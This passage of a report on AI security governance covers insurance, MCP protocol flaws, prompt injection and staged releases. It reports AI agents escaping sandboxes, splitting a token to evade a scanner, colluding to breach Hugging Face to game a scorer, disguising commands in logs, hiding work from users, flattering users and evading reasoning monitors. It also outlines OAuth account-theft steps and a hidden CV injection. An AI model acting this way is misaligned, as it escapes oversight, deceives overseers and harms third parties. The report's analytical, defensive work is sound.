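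| What goes wrong | Kind of problem | Does the guidance cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a hosted model's weights | Security | Yes |
| A downloaded model file runs hidden code | Security | Yes |
| Instructions hidden in an email make an assistant leak its user's files | Security | Yes, but no complete fix exists |
| A user gets a model to help with a crime | Mostly safety | Only in part, as a way of manipulating the system |
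| A model does harm that nobody asked it to do | Safety | No |

The two overlap, because a thief who steals a hosted model's weights gets the same freedom as anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Lai and Spring are right that other guardrails depend on security. But a developer could follow all of the guidance and still release a model that is very helpful to criminals, because they could misuse it without breaking into anything.

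The July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved both kinds of problem. A model used a flaw to escape its test environment. CISA wants vendors to eliminate such flaws, but its guidance barely addresses why the model tried to escape.

### Liability and insurance

Under a pledge, losses from insecure software still fall largely on customers and third parties. Liability would shift them to vendors, whose licenses usually disclaim responsibility for damage. In its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the White House asked Congress to make vendors liable for insecure software, but Congress did not. The EU's revised product liability rules, for products sold after 8 December 2026, treat software and AI systems as products, so an injured person has to prove a defect but not negligence. The EU dropped a separate directive on AI liability. In California, a 2024 bill known as SB 1047 would have made some AI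 developers liable for harm their models caused, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The argument for liability is that people take more care when they pay for the harm they cause. It fails when the harm is more than the company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer has $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only $10 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. A safeguard that costs $300 million and removes the risk would be well worth it for society, but the company would expect to lose money by buying it.

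Insurance might help, because insurers that have to pay for damage have a reason to demand precautions. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of fire. A homeowner who builds in brick gets nothing for protecting the neighbors, but an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every brick house. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he did the research before joining. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that doesn't have to pay for harm has little to insure.

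The US has already tried using insurance to improve cybersecurity. California's 2002 law on disclosing data breaches led to lawsuits, and companies bought insurance against them. In 2012 the US government brought experts together to find ways to expand the insurance market, hoping that insurers would learn which protections worked and give discounts for them.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, say that the cyber insurance market grew but did not do what people had hoped. Insurers had poor data, because companies didn't report most attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. A sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. They judged customers by questionnaire, but a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if some old accounts lack it. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry,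 so a retailer that spends $1 million on better security pays about the same premium as one with the same revenue that doesn't. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder to insure, because the systems are more complex and many companies rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. He adds that even a crude premium rises as a company does more business, which discourages some risk-taking. His best precedent is nuclear power, where insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be much closer than a government estimate of one in 20,000. This record is good evidence that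 insurers can price a rare disaster with little data, but weaker evidence that they prevent one, because the government was also licensing and inspecting the reactors.

Multi-factor authentication is the clearest success that supporters of cyber insurance can point to, but experts already understood it and insurers can check for it fairly easily. Nothing comparable exists yet for AI, such as a test showing that a model's refusals will hold. Many insurers are also trying to avoid covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. It also says that OpenAI's coverage reportedly stops at about $300 million, which would pay for 0.3 percent of the $100 billion disaster in the example. Abraham and Sharkey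 (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are less worried. They note that cyber insurance also started very small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States, and they expect AI coverage to develop the same way. They may well be right about the size of the market, but Schwarcz and Wolff are complaining about a large market that doesn't reward precautions.

Trout thinks AI companies should insure one another through a jointly owned nonprofit, as nuclear operators do for some of their risks. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer rules that apply before harm occurs, including mandatory audits and tests. All three want governments to make AI companies disclose more, because insurers and regulators need to know what has gone wrong. In cybersecurity, Congress did not require operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks until 2022, twenty years after California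 passed its breach notification law.

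## Protocols for AI agents: a current case of adoption before security

An AI agent has to call other software to search a company's records or send an email for a user. The most widely used format for these calls is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Companies adopted it within months, while its developers were still working out how a tool should check who was calling it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the early internet and warn that AI agents could develop a similar backlog of security problems.

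### What MCP does

Suppose five AI applications need to use the same ten tools. If every pair needs its own connection, developers have to write 50. If they all use MCP as a common format, developers have to implement it only 15 times, once for each application and each tool.

A small program called an MCP server provides access to each tool, and the AI application contains an MCP client. The client requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns it with a description of each tool in ordinary language. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the details, such as a customer's name. The client sends the request to the server, which carries it out, and the model reads the result before deciding what to do next.

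Some MCP servers run on the user's own machine, where the AI application starts them, while others are remote and accept connections over the internet. The first version of MCP didn't require remote servers to check who was connecting. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, attribute this to MCP's origins as a way to connect programs on one machine, where they can usually trust each other. ARPANET's designers were in a similar position when all their users were colleagues.

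| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP, with no required authentication |
| March 2025 | The specification adds authorization; OpenAI adopts MCP |
| June 2025 | Servers must check that a login token was issued for them |
| November 2025 | A new way for clients to identify themselves becomes the preferred one; the old one stays for compatibility |
| December 2025 | Anthropic donates MCP to a new foundation that it set up with OpenAI, Google and others |
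| February 2026 | A count finds over 70,000 potential servers |
| July 2026 | MCP's largest revision so far, with a 12-month policy for phasing out old features |

Bucknall and colleagues call the March 2025 authorization rules optional, while Zhou and colleagues call them mandatory. Presumably servers could still run without authorization, but those that offered a login had to follow the rules.

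MCP had as many potential servers after 15 months as the internet had hosts after about two decades. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a host is a whole computer, which can run many MCP servers, and because some potential servers may not work. Zhou and colleagues searched the internet and found 28,715 addresses that looked like MCP servers, but only 7,973 responded as one. They couldn't detect servers on private networks or on users' own machines, so their count is also incomplete.

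### Checking who is connecting

Of those 7,973 servers, 40.55 percent let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues looked at were tests or demonstrations, but one was an internal company system that its owner had left open by mistake. Anyone who connected to it could read over 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and home addresses.

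Another 30 percent used OAuth, an established standard that lets a program use someone's account without the password. The program sends the user to a login page. If the user approves, the login server sends a one-time code to the program's return address, and the program exchanges the code for a token, which works as a key to the account. The login server therefore needs a record of each program's return address. Registering every AI application by hand with every server would take far too much work, so the March 2025 version of MCP let programs register themselves automatically and supply their own return address.

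If the server accepts any address, an attacker can steal an account as follows:

1. The attacker registers a program whose return address leads to the attacker's own machine.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the real login page.
3. The victim sees a genuine page and approves the request.
4. The server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and uses the victim's account.

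This resembles the weakness that Bellovin described in TCP/IP, where the sending machine fills in its own address and nothing checks it. OAuth lets a server refuse any return address that isn't on an approved list, but few of the developers in the study had used this check.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers for such flaws. All of them had at least one, and 115, or 96.6 percent, had a flaw in self-registration. Bucknall and colleagues cite the 96.6 percent, but it applies only to public servers that let strangers register, not to MCP servers in general. Of the 2,428 servers using OAuth, 1,118 allowed self-registration. Zhou and colleagues excluded most of these because they were duplicates, didn't work or wouldn't let outsiders in. They excluded 316 because of strict company access controls, and these may well have been better protected than the rest.

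It also doesn't show that MCP is unusually insecure. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 ordinary OAuth providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed. The nearest equivalent figure for MCP is 119 out of 119. The two studies used different tests, but developers of MCP servers seem largely to have repeated a common mistake.

MCP's preferred method since November 2025 is for a program to identify itself by a web address where its maker publishes its details. A login server can then check the return address against that page. But MCP still allows self-registration as a fallback, because many programs depend on it and a server that refuses it may lose the people who use them. Browsers kept export-grade encryption for similar reasons, and attackers could still exploit it in 2015.

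### The dispute over local servers

Local servers have a different weak point, the command that starts them. The AI application reads this command from its settings and passes it to the operating system. Most developers build on MCP's official software kits, which run whatever command they are given. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in MCP's design.

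The company's researchers had started with GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that let users set up their own MCP server. They found that the machine hosting the tool would run any command entered in the settings, even if no server started. They report running commands on six live commercial services and list ten products with the weakness, three of which had a patch when the report came out.

OX Security also claims that the flaw affects software with over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. These figures suggest how far the code has spread, but they aren't counts of victims, and one developer can download the same package many times. OX also sells tools for detecting the problem.

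Anthropic told the researchers that the behavior was expected. It did not consider it a valid vulnerability because an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*. Anthropic later updated its security policy to say that developers should use local servers with caution and are responsible for securing their own code. The Model Context Protocol project's security page similarly says that starting a malicious local server is enough to let it run any code, and that the local connection "is not a sandbox".

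ARMO, another security company, defends this position. It argues that Jupyter, a tool that many data scientists use, has started programs from a settings file since about 2015, and nobody called that a critical vulnerability. ARMO adds that some popular code editors have a feature that runs commands as soon as someone opens a folder, whereas MCP at least requires approval of each server.

ARMO is right that starting a local program means running a command, and that a developer who lets strangers on a website choose that command has made a separate mistake. But Anthropic's reply fits an attack on someone's own settings file much better than the attack on GPT Researcher, where the machine's owner never approved the command. OX also says that the code editor Windsurf could be attacked without any action by the user. When ten products contain the same mistake, it makes sense to ask whether the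 shared kit could prevent it, which is the reasoning behind Secure by Design. Kevin Curran, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, sided with OX and called the research evidence of "a shocking gap" in basic AI infrastructure.

OX proposed that the kits run only commands on an approved list, or start only servers described in a verified file called a manifest. OX says one such change would immediately protect everything built on the kits. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the manifest rule would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a manifest. This is a clear case of path dependence, since there were no existing servers to break in November 2024 and tens of thousands 17 months later.

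A manifest would not have stopped every attack, though. Someone published an unofficial server for the email service Postmark and released 15 versions that behaved normally. A later version secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. The official registry of MCP servers has postponed checks such as source code scanning to a future release.

Kale (2026), who builds agent systems on MCP, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July 2026 revision moves still more security enforcement from the protocol to developers. Kale thinks that unless companies redesign their security too, they will be exposed to attacks their network tools can't detect.

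### Why prompt injection may not have a complete fix

Better logins and safer defaults would not stop prompt injection, because the hostile instructions arrive in the text an agent reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so.

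Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, but a database can keep commands and data apart, while a language model receives both as one text and only predicts how it is likely to continue. Developers can train a model to give their instructions priority, mark the untrusted text, or try to detect attacks. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but none guarantees that it will fail. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, since an attacker can always reword an instruction. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was.

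His argument is about current language models and doesn't rule out a future one that keeps instructions and data apart. But developers are already connecting current models to tools, which make the attack much more harmful. Fooling a recruiting model gets one candidate a good score, but a fooled agent can do anything its tools allow. MCP also lets attackers hide instructions in tool descriptions, which the model reads. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found this attack, called tool poisoning, in 5.5 percent of 1,899 servers.

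David C recommends assuming that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and using ordinary software to limit what the model can do. One simple rule is that while a model is handling material from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. Suppose an agent answers a company's support emails and can search its customer records. A stranger who writes in may not search those records, so the agent may not either while it handles the stranger's email. The agent could look up the sender's own order if the system could confirm who sent the email, but the system often can't confirm this.

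The rule would prevent much of the damage but make agents less useful. The Orange Book's secrecy labels similarly limited what a program could do, whatever it tried, and users found them hard to work with. David C accepts this tradeoff, writing that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

He also expects prompt injection to follow the same course as SQL injection. Attackers were using SQL injection by the late 1990s, and the attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites relied on databases and few had protected them. He says it took a decade of break-ins to produce better defaults, and that the flaw is now rare in websites. However, SQL injection had a fix that developers only needed to adopt. Developers would learn from a wave of prompt injection attacks to limit their agents' privileges, but they might still lack a complete fix.

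### How far the comparison holds

Like the internet's protocols, MCP becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and an incompatible change creates work for everyone already using it. Bucknall and colleagues say they have shown that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP are present, but they don't claim to have measured one, and they call for studies to find out whether it exists. The work of Zhou and colleagues is a start, but it covers only logins on public servers.

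They also list differences between MCP and the early internet. Public money paid for the early internet over decades, while private companies built MCP in months. Most of MCP's users are still technically skilled, and it isn't clear whether the general public will follow, as it did with the internet. Prompt injection resembles phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords. But people's weaknesses change slowly, while developers update models every few months. An update can make a model harder to fool or create a weakness that the protocol's designers did not expect.

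Bucknall and colleagues go further, advising policymakers to assume that AI agents will be at least as hard to secure as the internet. MCP's governance is a reason to doubt this. Two lead maintainers hold their positions for life and have the final say, and only eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, can hold the top tier of membership in the foundation that oversees MCP. The internet's standards body, by contrast, chooses many of its leaders through a committee of randomly selected participants. Bucknall and colleagues worry about this concentration of power but acknowledge that it might make security easier to impose. Kale reports that all four main software kits supported the July 2026 revision by the end of its first day. Most of the internet's security repairs had no such central push, though support in a kit doesn't update the servers already built with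 it. The same few people can also decline a change, as Anthropic did with OX's proposals.

The measures that spread HTTPS could also work for MCP where a fix exists, as it does for the login flaws. Bucknall and colleagues suggest free tools that scan and certify servers, software kits that warn users about uncertified ones, and rules requiring certification for critical uses. They add that such measures can spread only protections that already exist, and that nobody has yet designed many of the protections agents need.

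Prompt injection is one example, and checking whether an agent is staying within its authority is another. *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment* (Komaitis, 2026) discusses the second, following the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's model in July 2026. Internet protocols can confirm that a request comes from an approved program, but they can't easily be used to check whether an agent is still doing what its owner asked. Komaitis opposes responding with a more closed internet, because the openness that helped the agent also makes the network useful. He would rather make the network more trustworthy for agents, but he does not describe a protocol for doing so.

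## Releasing AI in stages and learning from use

OpenAI can change a hosted product for every customer at once, which MCP's maintainers cannot do, and it has based its release policy on this ability. Under the policy, which it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases stronger AI systems in steps and uses what it learns from each step to protect the next. The policy has a fairly good record with problems that customers could see. It did not prevent OpenAI's most serious known incident, in July 2026, because the company's models attacked another company during testing.

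### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020 and kept the model on its own servers, partly so that it could respond to misuse. By 2023 it was also arguing, in *Our approach to AI safety*, that society needs time to adjust to stronger AI and that people contribute more to decisions about the technology once they have used it. Its fullest statement came in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The argument is roughly:

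1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any mental task, will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It won't arrive in a sudden jump.
2. Each system is therefore similar enough to the next one to teach developers how to make it safe.
3. Theory and laboratory tests cannot predict everything that will happen in use.
4. So releasing each system, and watching what happens, makes the next one safer.

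The first premise, that progress is gradual, matters most. OpenAI says it used to expect a sudden jump, and that anyone who expects one should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. It gives this as the reason it held back GPT-2 in 2019. If progress is gradual, holding back a weak system wastes a chance to learn. OpenAI may still limit a future model to trusted users if it is too risky, or release a tool the model has developed without releasing the model itself.

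Use can reveal problems that tests miss. Suppose a model does something harmful in one session out of 10,000. If a developer tests it for 1,000 sessions, the problem has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing. If a small group of users then runs 50,000 sessions, the chance rises to 99 percent, with about five harmful sessions expected. If the model were released to everyone and used for 10 million sessions a day, about 1,000 sessions a day would be harmful. A small release can therefore be well worth the harm it causes, provided that somebody notices the harm when it happens and that five cases of it are tolerable.

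Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history in the 2025 statement. He also thought the statement favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI also says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize. But the company leaves the conditions for release to its Preparedness Framework, a separate document that it can revise.

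Brundage has a good point that the release of GPT-2 looks much more like an early form of iterative deployment than the opposite of it. OpenAI published the smallest version in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. It had feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so between releases it looked for signs of this and worked with outside researchers. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gained less time than it seems, since two researchers from Brown University had already published a model about the size of the full GPT-2 in August. And because OpenAI was releasing weights, it could not have reversed any of these steps.

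### Correcting a hosted model

A developer can correct a hosted model in several ways, which differ mainly in speed. Besides tightening the model's filters or withdrawing it, the developer can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, within hours. It can also go back to an earlier version of the model if it has kept one. Retraining takes longer because the developer has to collect examples of the failure, train the model on them and check that nothing else got worse.

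OpenAI used two of these methods within four days in April 2025. On the 25th it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and so had a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. Users soon complained. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of the 27th and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

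Conditions here were close to ideal for iterative deployment, because ordinary users could see the problem, OpenAI was the only company that had to act, and it had the old version ready. But the small trial missed a problem it should have caught. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. Flattery will therefore look like a success in a trial that measures whether people like the answers.

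*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a slower correction that OpenAI made in 2026, before any public release. The company had given some employees a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it was told to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but entrants in the public contest it was working on were supposed to post to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer it was running on, and posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and a series of later records built on it.

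In another case, a scanner blocked the model because its code contained a login token. The model split the token in two and had the program rejoin the halves as it ran. Each step could look acceptable alone, so controls that approve or block single actions were likely to miss the pattern.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and built a monitor that reads a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a few of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did nothing only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.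 This is a sensible procedure, but replaying old failures is a weak test of how the safeguards would handle new ones.

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it announced that it would not release the model generally, and that about 50 organizations would instead use it to look for flaws in important software, under a program called Project Glasswing. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and claimed the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. That was the company's own assessment, and calling a model too powerful to sell is also good publicity. But some independent developers agreed with the decision, including Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to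 me*.

The partners' findings support the decision. By 22 May, about six weeks later, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). People were still verifying these, so some may turn out to be less serious than they looked. Anthropic says that security work used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. In June the company offered access to about 150 more organizations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

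OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but little appeared. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of a specific ability, which the partners' results confirmed within weeks.

A head start is useful only if defenders finish the repairs before attackers get similar tools. The PHP emergency showed how slow repairs can be. Many of the flaws that Glasswing's partners found will probably still be unpatched in some systems when other models can find them too. The program also mainly helps the organizations that Anthropic chose and the people who use their software. Healey expects a similar pattern for AI's defensive benefits in general.

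### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

OpenAI faced a similar decision in September 2026. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach Critical, the highest threshold for hacking in its Preparedness Framework for dangerous abilities. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach this threshold. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them with no human involved, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

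OpenAI released Astra that month anyway, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the model's full abilities. People outside the program could not use Mythos Preview, whereas the public can use Astra, so safeguards have to keep them from using its dangerous hacking abilities.

By late October OpenAI had a second model for general use at the Critical level, GPT-6.1 Terra, priced at a tenth of what Astra cost per token (the chunks of text developers pay for). Help Net Security reports that OpenAI kept Astra's protections and offered Terra to most paying ChatGPT users and to outside developers. Terra came only eight weeks after Astra, the first model at this level, which left little time to learn from Astra.

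GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a check at release that worked. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, but said on 28 September that it would hold it back. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users about the work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. It would also push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a tradeoff between a lazy model that stops at every obstacle and one that exceeds its authority because it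 never stops.

These faults never reached the public. OpenAI lost nearly two months before it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). That is a modest delay, and OpenAI's willingness to accept it weakens the claim that companies will always release under competitive pressure.

Outsiders can't easily tell, though, where OpenAI sets its bar for releasing a model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's safety report on the new model. According to the report, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it does what people intend, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. That sounds like a milder form of one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The fault may be much smaller in the new model, but nobody can check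 this without comparable figures for GPT-6.1.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face was ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent, a separate running copy of a model, to work alone and without internet access. The agents could fetch software packages only through an internal server called Artifactory.

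OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report show how long the problem had been developing.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another on Artifactory, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed, but its observations did not lead to a security response |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on Artifactory | Staff traced an alert to the test and decided it could continue |
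| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Rebuilt it, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted the tests |
| 8–9 July | Built a new message board out of folder names and got back onto the internet | Did not notice |
| 10–13 July | Used leaked passwords and unknown flaws to run code on 41 Hugging Face servers, and copied four private code repositories | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Responded to an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

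As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts it, OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

OpenAI also invited investigators from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had inferred from ExploitGym's published description that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

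OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had calculated, and the attack could not have raised their scores. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but it agrees with Wijk and colleagues that the aim was to cheat on the test. Some agents refused to take part and described the attack as unethical in their written reasoning. Others noted that it was probably unauthorized but continued.

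Neither side's usual remedy would have prevented this. A staged release starts by giving a model to a few users, but the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but the incident involved only a test version without the safeguards that customers' copies have. A check at release would have come too late, and ExploitGym was the kind of test that supporters of safeguards-first want before release. CBS News notes that Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in July, when it said Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during testing.

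Better protection inside the company might have helped. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Both results come from reruns done with hindsight, so they probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked. Still, they suggest that the company already had much of what it needed. On 20 July, the day it connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, it published its account of the long-running model and the monitor that could pause a session, though nobody had been running OpenAI's reasoning monitors on ExploitGym.

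OpenAI needed several attempts to fix the problem. It cut its research systems off from much of the internet in July and paused some training in August. In September an agent still got through a gap in the restrictions and queried a public chatbot, so the company paused training again, as Mint reports. By 18 November it was training its strongest models with no live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass one safety review before employees use it for practical work and another before customers get it. But during the research stage, before either review, OpenAI depends mostly on isolation and monitoring, which failed in July.

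### When learning from failure doesn't work

The AI researcher John Wentworth makes the main objection to relying on this kind of learning in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that if this process works for AI, humanity will probably survive, and that if AI kills everyone, it will most likely be because the process broke down. He concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should work on the ways it can break down.

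Learning from use can fail when problems become hidden. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on the manager's dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, so the product is as bad as before but the manager can no longer see the faults. Wentworth thinks training a model on people's approval has the same effect, because it rewards answers that look good, including those whose faults people overlook. The GPT-4o update is a mild example, though people outside the trial recognized the fault within days.

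People may also not know what problems to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and publishes the plans, but nobody has asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Wentworth's historical example, like Gans's, is leaded gasoline, whose damage would not have shown up in a short laboratory test.

In some cases, the first failure would do too much harm for developers to rely on learning from use. If abilities jump suddenly, the first system after the jump has to be right from the start. The 50,000 sessions in the arithmetic example above are a good way to discover that a model gives bad advice, but if the model helps start an epidemic, discovering it that way is far too late.

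Some evidence of hidden problems emerged in 2026. In the safety report that Zvi quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. During the Hugging Face attack, agents looked for ways to change the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained at least one command disguised as another. These were small trials, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but people use the same transcripts to find out what went wrong.

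Supporters of iterative deployment reply that even if developers must get the most dangerous system right the first time, they can learn a great deal beforehand from weaker systems that fail in similar ways. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and smaller warnings came before it, from notes on a server to administrator rights. Staff saw several of these and let the tests go on or restarted them. About six and a half weeks passed between the first internet access in May and the break-in at Hugging Face, compared with more than 14 years between the Morris worm and Slammer. Warnings do come, but the people who see them have to be able to stop the work quickly. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

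*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds*, a 2025 reply to Wentworth, looks for a middle position. It starts with an AI that is fairly powerful, more or less under control, and willing to accept correction in situations like those in its training, and considers whether careful steps could lead from there to an AI that accepts correction everywhere. It still calls building a superintelligence of that kind reckless and likely to fail.

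Wentworth and OpenAI disagree less than it seems. OpenAI says that learning from use works if progress is gradual, and Wentworth says that people should worry about the cases in which it doesn't work. He gives no estimate of how likely those cases are. OpenAI's approach is often good for harms well short of extinction, such as flattery or fraud. Wentworth's argument also weakens the case for safeguards-first, because nobody can test before release for a danger that nobody has thought of. Someone who accepts his argument has more reason to slow the development of stronger systems, until researchers understand them better, than to add another test at release.

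### Who sees the failures and who can fix them

Many people could see a failure on the internet and many had to act to fix it, whereas a company that hosts an AI model sees most of the evidence of a failure and can fix it alone.

| Failure | Who noticed it | Who had to act | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Operators of infected machines | Programmers who wrote patches, then every affected site | About two days at most sites |
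| Windows flaw behind Blaster, 2003 | A research group | Microsoft, then every owner | 18 days for the patch, and tens of thousands of machines still lacked it 26 days later |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Users | OpenAI | About four days |
| OpenAI's test agents reaching the internet, 2026 | An OpenAI team | OpenAI | Four to six months, with several partial fixes |

The last two rows show that central control alone doesn't guarantee a quick fix. OpenAI had full authority over both problems, but it fixed the one the public was complaining about within days and took months over the one only its own staff could see. Publicity probably explains some of that difference, but not all of it, because the second problem was also much harder.

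A developer can learn more from each failure than the people who fought the Morris worm could. They had to take the program apart without an explanation from its author, while OpenAI could read what its agents had written as they worked. Outsiders learn much less. Anyone who caught a copy of an internet worm could study it, and many did, but the public usually learns about a failure inside an AI company only if the company or a victim reports it.

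Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken the same credentials that Hugging Face knew an attacker had stolen. OpenAI (2026) told the public the following day.

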